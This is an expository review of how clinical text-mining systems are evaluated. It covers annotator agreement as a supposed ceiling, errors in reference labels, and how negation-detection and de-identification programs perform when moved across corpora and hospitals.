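Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as the highest score a system could reach. *Text mining brain imaging reports*, for example, calls it an upper bound because nobody would expect an automatic method to outperform people. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this idea with help from a professional search service. They found several papers that asserted it and none that cited a source. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that had scored above the annotators'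 agreement. Among these, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

Boguslav and Cohen searched for exceptions, so their results can't show how common exceptions are. They argue that the exceptions are not just noise, because agreement and system score are strongly correlated across the 20 systems. That argument is weak, because even random pairs of numbers will be correlated if you keep only the pairs in which the second number is larger than the first. But one sound exception is enough to refute a ceiling, and Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to reach the same conclusion in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

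Agreement between annotators does not set a ceiling on a system's score. Suppose three annotators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree on 82% of the questions (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). If the third settles the disagreements between the first two, as in 2009, the final answer is the majority's and is right 97.2% of the time. A flawless system would therefore score 97.2%, far above the 82% agreement. A system that was right 90% of the time, like each annotator, would still score about 88%. So a system can score above the agreement figure without being more accurate than the people who made the reference.

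Something similar happened in a challenge on assigning diagnosis codes, where the reference was the majority choice of three annotators. *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* reports that, on the test notes, the first annotator's agreement with the other two was 75.8 and 67.3 (F1 out of 100). The paper's best system agreed with that annotator more closely than either colleague, at 79.2. The annotator's agreement with the majority was 84.6, but that figure is inflated because the annotator's own vote helped decide the majority. The researchers suggest that a fourth person, who could study the majority's habits but had no vote, would give a fairer measure of human performance.

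Agreement between annotators does limit a system's score when a question has no settled answer. If 20% of cases are so ambiguous that annotators in effect toss a coin, two annotators will agree on 90% of all cases. No system can be expected to score above 90% either, because it can't predict the tosses, and adding annotators doesn't help. Some of the disagreement over reasons for medication may come from such ambiguity. *SemClinBr*, a paper on a Portuguese clinical corpus, quotes earlier researchers' sensible view that agreement indicates how hard a task is but doesn't limit what a system can score.

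High agreement can also hide errors. If both annotators forget that the guidelines class allergies as "conditional", they will agree perfectly and the reference will be wrong. The arithmetic above is based on independent mistakes, but people who had the same training and read the same examples tend to make some of the same mistakes.

A better reference can raise a system's score even if the system stays the same. *Machine learning-enabled systematic review on coded healthcare data in heart failure research* describes a program that screened research papers (not patients' notes) alongside human reviewers. At first, the program's average kappa with the reviewers was 0.78, almost the same as the reviewers' 0.79 with each other. After a third person settled the reviewers' disagreements, the program's kappa rose to 0.87. In the group where the reviewers had agreed least, it rose from 0.72 to 0.95.

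### Audits of the reference labels

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) checked reference labels directly in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, a comparison of language models. They examined 40 sentences from each of four sets of notes and found an annotation error rate of 7.5%. The errors were items that the models had found and the annotators had missed. If the rate is a share of all 160 sentences, it amounts to 12 sentences, and the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 13%. One of the sets was 50 notes from the 2010 i2b2 corpus, but the team had annotated them again under its own guidelines, so the figure does not measure errors in the original 2010 labels.

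Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, looked only at conflicts between a model and the reference. They randomly sampled about 170 conflicts from each of three corpora, and two medical students judged whether the model was right, partly right or wrong. In the table, "extra" items appear only in the model's output (false positives), and "missed" items appear only in the reference.

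| Corpus | Conflict | Number | Model right | Partly right | Reference right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medications (n2c2 2018 discharge summaries) | Extra | 116 | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| | Missed | 57 | 21% | 14% | 65% |
| Symptoms (cancer progress notes) | Extra | 78 | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| | Missed | 91 | 2% | 16% | 81% |
| Diseases (research abstracts) | Extra | 120 | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| | Missed | 49 | 4% | 39% | 57% |

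In all three, most of the model's extra annotations were correct, while most of its omissions were errors. Human annotators seem to overlook things more often than they mark things that aren't there, as you would expect of people reading long notes. These oversights can make a model's measured precision much lower than its true precision. The two small models that the team trained to find medications both had a measured precision of 0.89. If 63% of such a model's false positives were really correct, its true precision would be about 0.96.

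These percentages warrant caution because both students co-wrote the paper and some of the judgements depend on definitions. The examples of extra symptoms include "sepsis" and "myelosuppression" (a fall in blood cell production), which are described in the paper's notes as diagnoses or side effects confused with symptoms. Auditing only the conflicts also leaves out items that the model and the annotators both missed. Vedula and colleagues suggest that their precision and F1 scores may be lower bounds. That is reasonable for precision, but adding the shared omissions to the reference would lower recall and could lower F1.

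### What missing labels do to a close ranking

Suppose a set of notes contains 100 true mentions of drugs, but the reference lists only 94. A flawless system returns all 100. It gets 94 true positives, six false positives and no false negatives, so its precision is 0.94, its recall is 1.00 and its F1 is about 0.97.

A second system finds 92 of the listed mentions and one of the six unlisted ones. Its precision is 92/93, its recall is 92/94 and its F1 is about 0.98. That is a point and a half higher than the first system's F1, although the second system misses seven drugs and the first misses none. A third system that missed only the six drugs the annotators missed would get a perfect score.

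Missing labels distort a ranking less when they lower every system's score by about the same amount, and most when the systems differ in kind. A classifier trained on notes from the same annotators can learn to skip the items they skip, while a system built from a drug dictionary or a general language model will keep returning those items and losing points for them. This may explain part of another result from Vedula and colleagues, in which a small model reached an F1 of 0.91 on medications when trained on human labels and 0.87 when trained on labels from large language models. The human labels were probably better in some ways, but they also came from the same annotation project as the test labels.

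In the 2009 ranking, the second to fifth systems scored 82.1, 81.2, 80.3 and 79.7. The test notes contained 8,936 medication entries, so one point corresponds to roughly 90 entries. The teams' annotations differed from the experts' by up to ten points of F1, and a different reference could easily have changed the order of these four systems. The winner's first place, with a score of 85.7, is safer, though its 3.6-point lead could also shrink or grow. Significance tests like MITRE's don't address uncertainty in the reference, because they test whether a gap could be due to luck in the choice of notes or items and treat the reference labels as correct.

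### Starting from machine suggestions

More annotation and more checking would help, but both are slow. *Web 2.0-Based Crowdsourcing for High-Quality Gold Standard Development* describes a corpus of clinical trial announcements in which two annotators each spent 20 days on medication names and types, and another 20 days on details such as dose. For *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, researchers recruited 15 clinicians to label 300 samples from intensive care. Ten of the clinicians quit, and the work took about 15 months.

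Many projects therefore have a program mark the notes first and then ask people to correct the result. *Replicating medication trend studies using ad hoc information extraction* describes a hospital search tool whose builders did this to save time. They automatically marked 600 medication sections using drug terms they had already collected, corrected the marks by hand, and used the corrected version to test how well their tool found drugs. If their list lacked a drug name, the program would not have marked it, and the tool might not have searched for it either. The test would then have missed the tool's error unless an annotator had noticed the unmarked drug.

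How much time a draft saves depends on the kind of errors it contains. An annotator can delete a wrong mark in a second, but has to read the whole note to notice a missing one, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save. Pooling the three fullest outputs in 2009 was therefore sensible, because it left annotators with fewer missing marks to find, even though they had more wrong ones to delete. Drafts from language models can instead leave too much unmarked. The pair of 2024 models that Vedula and colleagues chose for labelling medications had a precision of 0.91 but a recall of 0.79, so annotators who checked only the existing marks would miss about a fifth of the medication text.

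Hu and colleagues see their audit as a sign that models could improve such drafts, because the models caught what people had missed. Both views can be right, since a person and a model that overlook different things will overlook less together. But this works only if the person keeps reading independently. If annotators come to trust the draft, its omissions will pass into the reference standard, and the model that wrote it will score well for repeating them. A reference made from one model's draft is therefore a poor test of that model, or of similar models that make the same mistakes.

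Correcting annotations in stages also removes the usual check on quality, which is agreement between independent annotators. For the medication corpus in *Granular by design*, clinical staff corrected an automatic draft, and an experienced pharmacist then corrected their version. The researchers did not calculate agreement because the pharmacist had not annotated the notes independently, a limitation they acknowledge. A project can restore the check by having two people annotate a random sample of notes without the draft and comparing their version with the corrected one. The 2009 organisers did something similar when they gave their experts the raw summaries. A project can also plant a few errors in the draft and count how many the annotators fix.

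## Negation detection tested on four corpora

Even a carefully checked reference standard covers only one set of notes and follows one project's guidelines. In 2014 researchers tested the same programs against four reference standards on negation detection, a task that many people in the field considered solved. A program receives a concept in a sentence, such as "wheezing", and decides whether the writer means that the patient does not have it. Doctors routinely record absent findings because ruling things out is part of making a diagnosis. A program that misses the "no" in "no wheezing" records the opposite of what the doctor wrote.

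### How NegEx works

The best-known method is NegEx, a short set of rules that Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (2001). It works in five steps:

1. Divide the note into sentences and remove the punctuation.
2. Find the names of findings and diseases by matching the text against a medical vocabulary, and treat each name as one word.
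3. Set aside phrases that only look like negations, such as "gram negative" (a type of bacterium) and "not ruled out".
4. Look for real negation phrases. Most of them, such as "no", "denied" and "no evidence of", negate what follows. A few, such as "unlikely", negate what comes before.
5. Mark a concept as negated if no more than five words separate it from the phrase.

In "extremities showed no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema", the rules correctly negate cyanosis (bluish skin) and edema (swelling). But they would also negate sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) in "showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", because only four words separate it from "no". *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method with termination terms, words such as "but" that end the reach of a negation.

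The first test used 1,000 sentences from intensive care discharge summaries in Pittsburgh. NegEx found 77.8% of the conditions that physicians had judged absent, and 84.5% of the conditions it marked as absent really were. Three phrases ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") produced 82% of its correct answers, which explains why such simple rules work. About a third of the false positives came from "versus", which the developers had included in the list of negation phrases although it expresses doubt in phrases like "pneumonia versus bronchitis". It was wrong all 16 times it came up.

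NegEx's precision varied on other notes. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* (Skeppstedt, 2011) cites one evaluation in which it averaged 97% across ten further types of note, and another in which it ranged from 19% to 84% on pathology reports, depending on the section. A Swedish translation of the rules had almost the same recall as the original but a precision of only 75.2%. One cause was the word "icke" ("non-"), which begins the names of diseases the patient does have, such as non-allergic asthma.

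*Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) lists seven negation systems, five of them with published F1 scores between 93 and 95 out of 100. The developers had tested these systems on different notes, usually from a single hospital, but many practitioners concluded that a simple, general solution existed.

### The corpora and the classifier

Wu and colleagues used four corpora, which differ in much more than their hospitals.

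| Corpus | Source | Concepts marked | Negated, training | Negated, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Mayo Clinic radiology notes; breast cancer notes from Group Health in Seattle | Six groups, including diseases, drugs and body parts | 918 | 48 of 1,154 (4.2%) |
| i2b2 | The 2010 challenge notes | Problems only | 2,535 | 3,609 of 18,550 (19.5%) |
| MiPACQ | Mayo Clinic notes, medical encyclopaedia articles, doctors' questions | Up to 17 groups | 1,681 | 158 of 1,721 (9.2%) |
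| NegEx | Sentences from 120 Pittsburgh reports of six types | Findings and diseases | None | 491 of 2,371 (20.7%) |

The researchers compared an unmodified version of NegEx with a new support vector machine classifier that is now part of cTAKES, a free program for analysing clinical text. For each concept, the classifier considers which words appear within three, five or ten words on either side, and the exact position of the nearest ones. It also uses negation cues from an expert list and the grammar of the sentence. In "no evidence of coughing, rales, or wheezing", "wheezing" is more than five words from "no" if you count the commas, but a grammatical analysis still connects the two.

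As in the 2010 assertion task, both methods received the correct concepts. The researchers trained the classifier on each corpus, tested it on the others, and then tried several combinations. When they trained the classifier on the NegEx set, they did not count its score on that set.

### How the scores changed

The table gives F1 for the negated concepts. Bold marks classifiers whose training data came only from the corpus being tested.

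| Method | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified NegEx rules | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| Trained on SHARP | **93.5** | 80.7 | 61.2 | 87.3 |
| Trained on i2b2 | 74.7 | **93.6** | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| Trained on MiPACQ | 72.9 | 82.6 | **73.6** | 59.3 |
| Trained on the NegEx set | 58.6 | 81.1 | 70.6 | |
| Trained on the three other corpora | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |
| Trained on all four | 89.7 | 92.6 | 75.3 | |

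The rules did best on reports from Pittsburgh, where their developers had written and refined them. The classifier trained on i2b2 did equally well there, but Pittsburgh had also supplied just over half of the i2b2 training notes, so this was not a clean test of the classifier at an unfamiliar hospital.

No method was best on all four corpora. On the NegEx set, the rules beat the classifier trained on MiPACQ by 36 points, but on i2b2 that classifier was slightly ahead. On SHARP and i2b2, training on the three outside corpora combined gave the best result of any method that used no local training data. On the NegEx set, it scored 25 points lower than training on i2b2 alone. A hospital without annotated notes of its own could not have known which of these results would apply to it.

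The SHARP scores call for some caution because the test set has only 48 negated concepts. The classifier trained on i2b2 (74.7) did not score significantly higher than the rules (62.3), but the locally trained classifier (93.5) scored significantly higher than the one trained on i2b2. The scores imply that the local classifier mislabelled six of the 1,154 concepts and the one trained on i2b2 mislabelled between 20 and 25. Local training helped least on MiPACQ, where the local classifier scored only 73.6, not significantly better than the rules. The mixture of notes, encyclopaedia articles and questions may make that corpus hard even for a program trained on it.

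Adding more i2b2 training data did not close the gap. Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on random samples of the i2b2 notes, from 10% up to 100%. Its score on the i2b2 test notes was still rising at 100%, but its scores on SHARP and MiPACQ levelled off at about 20%, or roughly 500 negated concepts. The other 2,000 or so added almost nothing on those two corpora. Training on SHARP's own 918 examples gave a much better score on SHARP than training on all 2,535 from i2b2.

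### How prevalence changes F1

Part of the variation between columns may have nothing to do with how well a program copes with unfamiliar notes. F1 depends on precision, and precision depends on prevalence, here the share of concepts that are negated. If *p* is the prevalence, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity (the share of non-negated concepts that the program correctly leaves alone), then

Precision = rp / [rp + (1 − s)(1 − p)]

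Suppose a program has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on every corpus. The table shows the results for 10,000 concepts at the prevalence found in the i2b2 and SHARP test sets.

| | i2b2 (19.5%) | SHARP (4.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negated concepts | 1,950 | 420 |
| Correctly marked as negated | 1,755 | 378 |
| Missed | 195 | 42 |
| Wrongly marked as negated | 403 | 479 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.44 |
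| F1 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The program behaves identically on both, but its F1 falls by 26 points because SHARP has fewer negations to find and more other concepts to mislabel. The NegEx rules lost 20 points between the same two corpora, so prevalence alone could explain a drop of that size. But it can't explain why the classifier trained on i2b2 scored 19 points lower on SHARP than the local one, because both were tested on the same data.

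*Negation recognition in clinical natural language processing*, a 2023 paper from Spain by Argüello-González, Aquino-Esperanza and colleagues, combined NegEx rules with a neural network and reported an F1 of 0.85 on their company's own notes, but 0.99 and 0.96 on two public corpora. The two public test sets contained only concepts that counted as negated, so false positives were impossible and precision had to be 1.00. A program that labelled everything as negated would have had a perfect score. The researchers suggest that their own notes were linguistically harder, which may partly explain the gap, since recall was also higher on the public corpora.

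### What counts as negated

The annotation guidelines also differ. Under the i2b2 rules, "afebrile" (without fever) counts as an absent problem because annotators had to judge what the writer meant. The other three corpora require a separate negating word such as "no", so "afebrile" does not count as negated. The i2b2 test set has 299 single-word concepts of this kind, 124 of them "afebrile". A program that missed all 299 but made no other mistakes would have a recall of 91.7 and an F1 of about 96, four points below a perfect score. The classifiers trained elsewhere scored 10 to 13 points below the local one.

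Argüello-González and colleagues dealt with the same mismatch by removing words such as "afebril" from one of the public corpora before testing. This makes the comparison fairer to their program but the score less useful to anyone who needs to know whether patients had a fever.

The corpora also differ in how much text annotators marked as a concept. In the NegEx set, a whole statement such as "Right ventricular function is normal" can be one concept, while SHARP mostly uses the longest phrase that matches a medical vocabulary. i2b2 uses full noun phrases, which fall between the two in length. These choices change which words fall inside the concept and how far the concept is from a negation.

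The types of concept annotated may also explain some of the NegEx rules' low score on SHARP. Body parts make up half of the SHARP test set, and none of them is negated. (The paper's breakdown by type has the SHARP and MiPACQ columns swapped, but the counts show which is which.) In a sentence such as "no edema in the left leg", the rules would mark the leg as negated along with the edema. That would be an error on SHARP, whereas i2b2 has no separate concept for the leg.

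Wu and colleagues found no single factor that explained the losses. Longer concepts were harder in every corpus, but differences in the guidelines on length did not explain the results. Training on the NegEx set, where a concept can be a whole phrase, worked about as well as training on the mostly short concepts of SHARP and MiPACQ. Those two corpora also cover similar types of concept, yet the classifiers trained on them had different results on individual types. The most useful clues were much the same in every corpus, mainly a nearby "no". An exception was "denies", which ranked 13th among the clues overall but 1,195th in SHARP, because radiologists rarely report what a patient told them. A program trained on SHARP therefore learns little about a word that other doctors use often. This doesn't explain why MiPACQ was the hardest corpus.

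The design could not fully separate these causes. Nobody had annotated the same notes under two sets of guidelines, so every change of corpus changed the hospital, the type of note and the guidelines at once. Later studies have kept the guidelines fixed while changing the hospital. The distinction may matter little at first to a hospital choosing a tool, since its notes and definitions will usually both differ from the developers'.

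### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation means adjusting a program trained on one kind of text so that it works on another. Wu and colleagues tried a simple method that makes a general copy of each clue and a separate copy for each corpus. With four corpora, the clue "'denies' appears in the ten words before the concept" becomes five clues. A training example from SHARP activates the general copy and the SHARP copy. The classifier can then learn that a nearby "no" is useful in every corpus, while "denies" is useful only in some. At test time, someone has to tell the classifier which corpus a note comes from.

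Adding the copies to training on all four corpora raised the score from 89.7 to 97.9 on SHARP and from 92.6 to 93.9 on i2b2, but lowered it from 75.3 to 73.9 on MiPACQ. Only the i2b2 gain was statistically significant. Training on i2b2 alone gave 93.6, so that gain mostly recovered what the classifier had lost when other corpora were mixed in. The 97.9 on SHARP corresponds to two errors, compared with six for local training. The method also requires annotated notes from the target hospital.

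Miller, Bethard and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Clinical Negation Detection*, tried to do without those annotations. They tested the cTAKES classifier on the larger training portions of the corpora, which gives steadier estimates. Without adaptation, the average F1 on an unfamiliar corpus was 0.71. The best methods raised it to 0.74, while local training gave between 0.75 and 0.93. In one of the best methods, the classifier labels the target notes and is then trained on its highest-confidence labels. Wu and colleagues had found in 2014 that i2b2 was probably the most useful corpus to train on, but in this study it was the weakest source and MiPACQ the strongest.

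A more basic objection is that most adaptation methods need the source and target notes in one place. Laparra, Bethard and Miller (2020) point out in *Rethinking domain adaptation for machine learning over clinical language* that privacy rules usually prevent this. They found more than 60 recent papers on domain adaptation, of which 15 concerned clinical text and only one mentioned limits on sharing data. They classify methods by what the source hospital can release: annotated text, a table of clues and labels without the text, or only a trained model. Copying clues requires either the annotated text or the table. Releasing only a trained model is the most realistic option for hospitals and had been studied the least. They recommend that every new corpus include notes from at least two institutions or departments, and that shared tasks include a version where teams never see the source notes.

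Several of the same researchers then organised such a task, which Laparra, Su and colleagues (2021) describe in *SemEval-2021 Task 10*. Teams received a language model already trained on the SHARP notes, but not the notes themselves, and had to adapt it to intensive care progress notes from Boston. Without adaptation, the model's F1 was 0.834 on the Partners portion of i2b2 and 0.660 on the intensive care notes. Recall fell from 0.818 to 0.516 while precision rose from 0.851 to 0.917, so the lower prevalence (10% instead of 20%) was not the main cause this time. The model missed nearly half of the negations, and each miss would add to the patient's record a condition that the doctor had ruled out.

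The best entry raised F1 to 0.822. The team wrote a short list of negation words, automatically labelled nouns within three words of them as negated, and trained the model first on these labels and then on its own output. In effect, the team used a rule much like NegEx to adapt a neural network to the new notes. Further training on the annotated i2b2 notes alone gave an F1 of only 0.730.

### Later language models

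Newer models score higher on familiar notes but can still do poorly on unfamiliar ones. Miller, Laparra and Bethard (2021), in *Domain adaptation in practice*, trained RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on colon cancer notes. Its F1 for negation was 0.950 on other colon cancer notes, 0.833 on brain cancer notes from the same institution and 0.583 on notes about pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs). The older cTAKES classifier scored lower on both sets of cancer notes but higher on the pulmonary hypertension notes, at 0.625. A team that chose its model by the cancer results would therefore have picked the weaker one for pulmonary hypertension. Further training on unannotated pulmonary hypertension notes barely changed RoBERTa's negation score.

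Prompting a large language model avoids some of this, because a hospital can write its own definitions into the prompt. Weng, Huang and colleagues tested three such models on radiology reports from a Taiwanese hospital group in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label-Efficient Negation Detection* (2026). Given written rules and 10 annotated examples, the models reached F1 scores of 0.974 (GPT-5.3 Chat), 0.957 (Gemma 4) and 0.950 (Qwen3.6-Plus). Smaller models trained on 4,200 annotated local reports reached 0.982 to 0.985. The researchers estimated that writing the prompt took 6 to 12 hours and annotating the training reports took 63 to 126.

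That is a large saving for a small loss of accuracy, but it still required local work. A radiologist refined the prompt on about 80 of the group's own reports, and the definitions were unusual. If a scan shows no sign of a stroke and the report advises an MRI "to exclude hyperacute infarct", the infarct counts as negative, because the hospital does not want the advice to trigger an alert. Annotators following the i2b2 guidelines might well call it "possible". Nearly half of the test concepts were negative, which also favours a high F1. The imaginary program with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would score about 0.92 on this test set. All the reports came from one hospital group, and Weng and colleagues say their approach still needs external validation.

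Results can be much worse without local examples. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* (2025) found that two general models, GLiNER and one from Mistral AI, were unreliable on negation in German emergency notes, while a model trained for the task did consistently well. Benchmarks may not reveal such weaknesses. *BRIDGE* (2025), a large collection of tests for language models, includes a negation task whose 2,376 sentences from 120 Pittsburgh reports match the description of the NegEx set. Unmodified rules had already scored 95.3 on that set in 2014, so a high score on the task is weak evidence that a model can handle negation in another hospital's notes.

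## De-identification systems tested on unfamiliar records

A doctor may notice and correct the false statement that a negation error puts into one patient's record, but a de-identification error is usually permanent. Once a hospital has released its notes, nobody can remove a name from every copy. In 2016 the organisers of a shared task tested how well existing programs find identifiers in a kind of record they had not been built for.

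### Why recall matters more than F1

HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" rule lists 18 kinds of identifier that a hospital must remove, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers and every part of a date except the year. A de-identification program finds these in the text and replaces each with a label or an invented substitute. It has to use context, because a word that is harmless in one sentence can be identifying in another. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* gives the example of a patient called John London. People can also do this work, but Lee, Filannino and Uzuner (2019), in *An Empirical Test of GRUs and Deep Contextualized Word Representations on De-Identification*, cite an average of 87 seconds per note, so a million notes would take about 24,000 hours.

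A recall that would be excellent in most extraction tasks can still leave many names in the text. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* reports on a program with an estimated recall of 0.94. In 1,836 nursing notes, it missed 78 identifiers, 49 of which were full or partial names. That is one missed name for every 37 notes, and at that rate a million notes would contain about 27,000.

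Many researchers treat 95% as an acceptable level, according to Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer (2018), in *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives*. The psychiatric records in the 2016 challenge had an average of 34 identifiers each. If a program has a 95% chance of finding each identifier, and its errors are independent, it will find all of them in only 17% of records with 34 identifiers (0.95 to the power of 34). With a 99% chance, it will do so in 71%. Real errors cluster, since a program that doesn't recognise an unusual surname may miss it every time. More records would therefore be fully de-identified than this calculation suggests, but the others could reveal the same name repeatedly.

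Not every missed identifier reveals who someone is, and replacing the detected ones with invented substitutes offers some protection because a reader can't easily tell a leaked name from the false ones around it. But minor details can identify a person when combined. Yogarajan and colleagues recall that someone picked out Massachusetts Governor Weld's health records from supposedly anonymous data on state employees' hospital visits.

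False positives also do harm, though of a different kind. A program that takes "Parkinson" for a surname deletes a diagnosis. Some evaluators therefore use F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Suppose one program has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.80, and another has the reverse. Both have an F1 of 0.87, but their F2 scores are 0.83 and 0.92. Even F2 combines two different kinds of harm in one number, so a hospital should also look at recall by itself, especially for patients' names.

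### The 2016 challenge

The challenge takes its name, CEGS N-GRID, from a psychiatric research project at Harvard Medical School. The organisers took 1,000 initial psychiatric evaluations from Partners HealthCare and replaced the real identifiers with invented ones for the teams to find. Psychiatrists write at length about a patient's family, work and past, so these records contain much more personal detail than ordinary discharge summaries.

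In the first track of CEGS N-GRID (2016), which the organisers called "sight unseen", teams ran their existing programs, without further training or modification, on 600 records. The output was due within three days of the records' release. The organisers then released the reference annotations for those records, and teams in the ordinary track had two months to train on them before a test on the other 400.

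Nine teams entered the first track, where the best F1 score was 0.799, and 15 entered the second, where it was 0.914. The organisers report these results in *De-identification of psychiatric intake records* (2017) and conclude that existing systems do not generalise well without training data from the new source, and that de-identification is still not a solved problem.

The same team, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, won both tracks. Scores dropped faster down the rankings in the sight-unseen track than in the ordinary one. Yogarajan and colleagues report sight-unseen scores of 0.527 for the fifth team and 0.186 for the seventh, while the tenth team in the ordinary track scored 0.718.

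A program can score very low and still remove most identifiers, because the official score required exact boundaries and the correct one of 30 types, such as "doctor", "hospital" or "city". A program that found every name but didn't separate doctors from patients would lose many points even though it left no names in the text.

Lee, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *A hybrid approach to automatic de-identification of psychiatric notes*, give figures that avoid this problem. Their team, from the University of Texas in Houston, came second in both tracks. When scored on single words, regardless of identifier type, their unmodified system found 76% of the identifying words in the sight-unseen records. Their system for the ordinary track found 93%.

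### What the gap between the tracks shows

The 11.5-point gap between the winning scores doesn't measure what local training adds, because the two tracks had different teams and different test records. The second track also gave teams time to write new rules and change their methods. Lee, Filannino and Uzuner point out that the sight-unseen systems were trained on different data, so the scores can't show which method transfers best.

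Two controlled experiments answer the question better. In each, the researchers kept the program fixed and changed only the notes, which came from the 2016 set and the 2014 i2b2 challenge. The 2014 challenge used the records of 296 patients with diabetes. The first row of the table is for the Houston team's original program, a conditional random field. The other two rows are for versions of NeuroNER, a neural network, that Lee, Filannino and Uzuner tested. The second version also uses word representations that change with the surrounding sentence.

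| Program | 2014 to 2014 | 2014 to 2016 | 2016 to 2016 | 2016 to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional random field | 0.920 | 0.743 | 0.876 | |
| NeuroNER | 0.917 | 0.682 | 0.881 | 0.679 |
| NeuroNER with context | 0.928 | 0.726 | 0.890 | 0.714 |

Each column heading gives the training notes and then the test notes. The conditional random field scored 13 points higher on the same 400 psychiatric records when it was trained on psychiatric records instead of the 2014 notes, even though the psychiatric training set has only 600 records and the 2014 corpus has 1,304. Most of the gain was in recall, which rose from 0.67 to 0.83.

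The last column shows that NeuroNER's score fell because it was tested on different notes from those it was trained on, not just because psychiatric records are harder. If difficulty were the only cause, a program trained on psychiatric records should do well on the 2014 notes. Instead, NeuroNER's score fell by 20 points, from 0.881 to 0.679, nearly as much as the 23 points it lost in the other direction.

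Psychiatric records also seem somewhat harder to de-identify. The best score in 2014 was 0.936, two points above the best in 2016, although the later teams could draw on two more years of research. All three programs in the table also scored lower on 2016 notes than on 2014 notes when trained on the matching corpus. Lee, Wu and colleagues suggest that the psychiatric notes may be more difficult or may require more training data.

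The 2016 psychiatric records have 1.8 identifiers per 100 words, compared with 3.6 in the 2014 notes, according to counts given by Lee, Filannino and Uzuner. This casts doubt on a common explanation for the difficulty, which is that psychiatric notes have a higher density of identifiers, as Yogarajan and colleagues describe them. The 2016 records do have more identifiers each, 34 compared with 22, but they are three times as long. Lower density can reduce precision, as it did with rare negations, but it doesn't explain a fall in recall.

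A system's ranking on familiar notes was also a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones. The basic version of NeuroNER was half a point better than the conditional random field when both had trained on psychiatric records, but six points worse when both had trained on the 2014 notes. The second comparison is not entirely fair, because the conditional random field had trained on the whole 2014 corpus and NeuroNER on only part of it. Testing only on familiar notes would also have understated the benefit of NeuroNER's context-sensitive version, which improved on the basic one by about one point on those notes and by about four on unfamiliar ones.

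These drops happened under fairly easy conditions. Both corpora came from Partners HealthCare and used the same types of identifier, so the programs faced a new kind of note but not a new hospital group. Organisers added one in a 2022 challenge. Even the earlier test went further than most de-identification studies, which train and test within a single institution, according to *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*.

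Some of the work of adapting a system to local records has little to do with medicine. Some words in the 2016 records had run together, probably when someone exported them from the hospital's system. One example is "winterHx", where "winter" is part of a date and "Hx" is short for "history". The Houston team wrote a rule to split such words and added patterns for the local record numbers and forms. With these changes, and with extra clues and the 2014 notes as added training data, the system reached 0.907. The 2014 notes contributed only about half a point. Another hospital's notes may not add much once a program has several hundred local records.

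### The identifiers that systems missed

The Houston team's final system did well on identifiers with a regular form and badly on those that people can write in many ways. The table shows its recall on the 2016 test records, counting an identifier as found only if the system marked its exact boundaries and gave it the correct type.

| Identifier | Recall |
|---|---|
| Doctors' names | 0.96 |
| Dates | 0.95 |
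| Ages | 0.94 |
| Cities | 0.89 |
| Patients' names | 0.85 |
| Hospitals | 0.82 |
| Street addresses | 0.68 |
| Professions | 0.64 |
| Other organisations | 0.61 |

Professions are hard to detect because they are not always written as job titles. The annotators marked "dancing" and "leads a development team" as professions, for example. HIPAA allows professions to stay in the text, although they can identify a patient.

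The system found doctors' names more reliably than patients' names, although a leaked patient's name does far more damage. Doctors' names usually follow "Dr.", and the training notes contained nearly twice as many examples of them. Of the 837 patient names in the test records, the system marked 713 correctly and gave 58 the wrong type. It missed the other 66 or got their boundaries wrong. If each of those 66 was in a different record, one record in six would still contain all or part of a patient's name.

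The 58 names with the wrong type are a much smaller problem. In "KC denies feelings of depression", the system labeled the patient's initials as a hospital. It would still remove them, and a reader would only see a confusing label. Some other errors exist only because of the scoring. The system lost points for marking "Wednesday" and "4/17/94" as two dates, even though it had covered both, because the reference had them as one.

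Official F1 scores can therefore make a program look more dangerous than it is, but they can also hide the most serious errors. Patients' names made up only 6% of the identifiers in the test records, so a program could miss every one and still have an overall recall of 0.94.

### Six tools on four corpora

A hospital that can't train its own de-identification program will probably download one. The Department of Veterans Affairs tested this option on its own notes. *Evaluating current automatic de-identification methods with Veteran's health administration clinical documents* (Ferrández, South and colleagues, 2012) examined whether any of five existing programs could reach a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.80 without local training. None did. The best recall was 0.78, even when partial matches counted. Rule-based programs had better recall, and machine-learning programs had better precision.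 Training on the department's notes raised the best F2 from 0.67 to 0.79.

Heider and Meystre (2024) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification Natural Language Processing*. They ran six free programs, without retraining, on the corpora from the 2006, 2014 and 2016 challenges and on 728 notes from their own institution, the Medical University of South Carolina. Those notes still contained real identifiers, which are replaced with invented ones in the challenge corpora.

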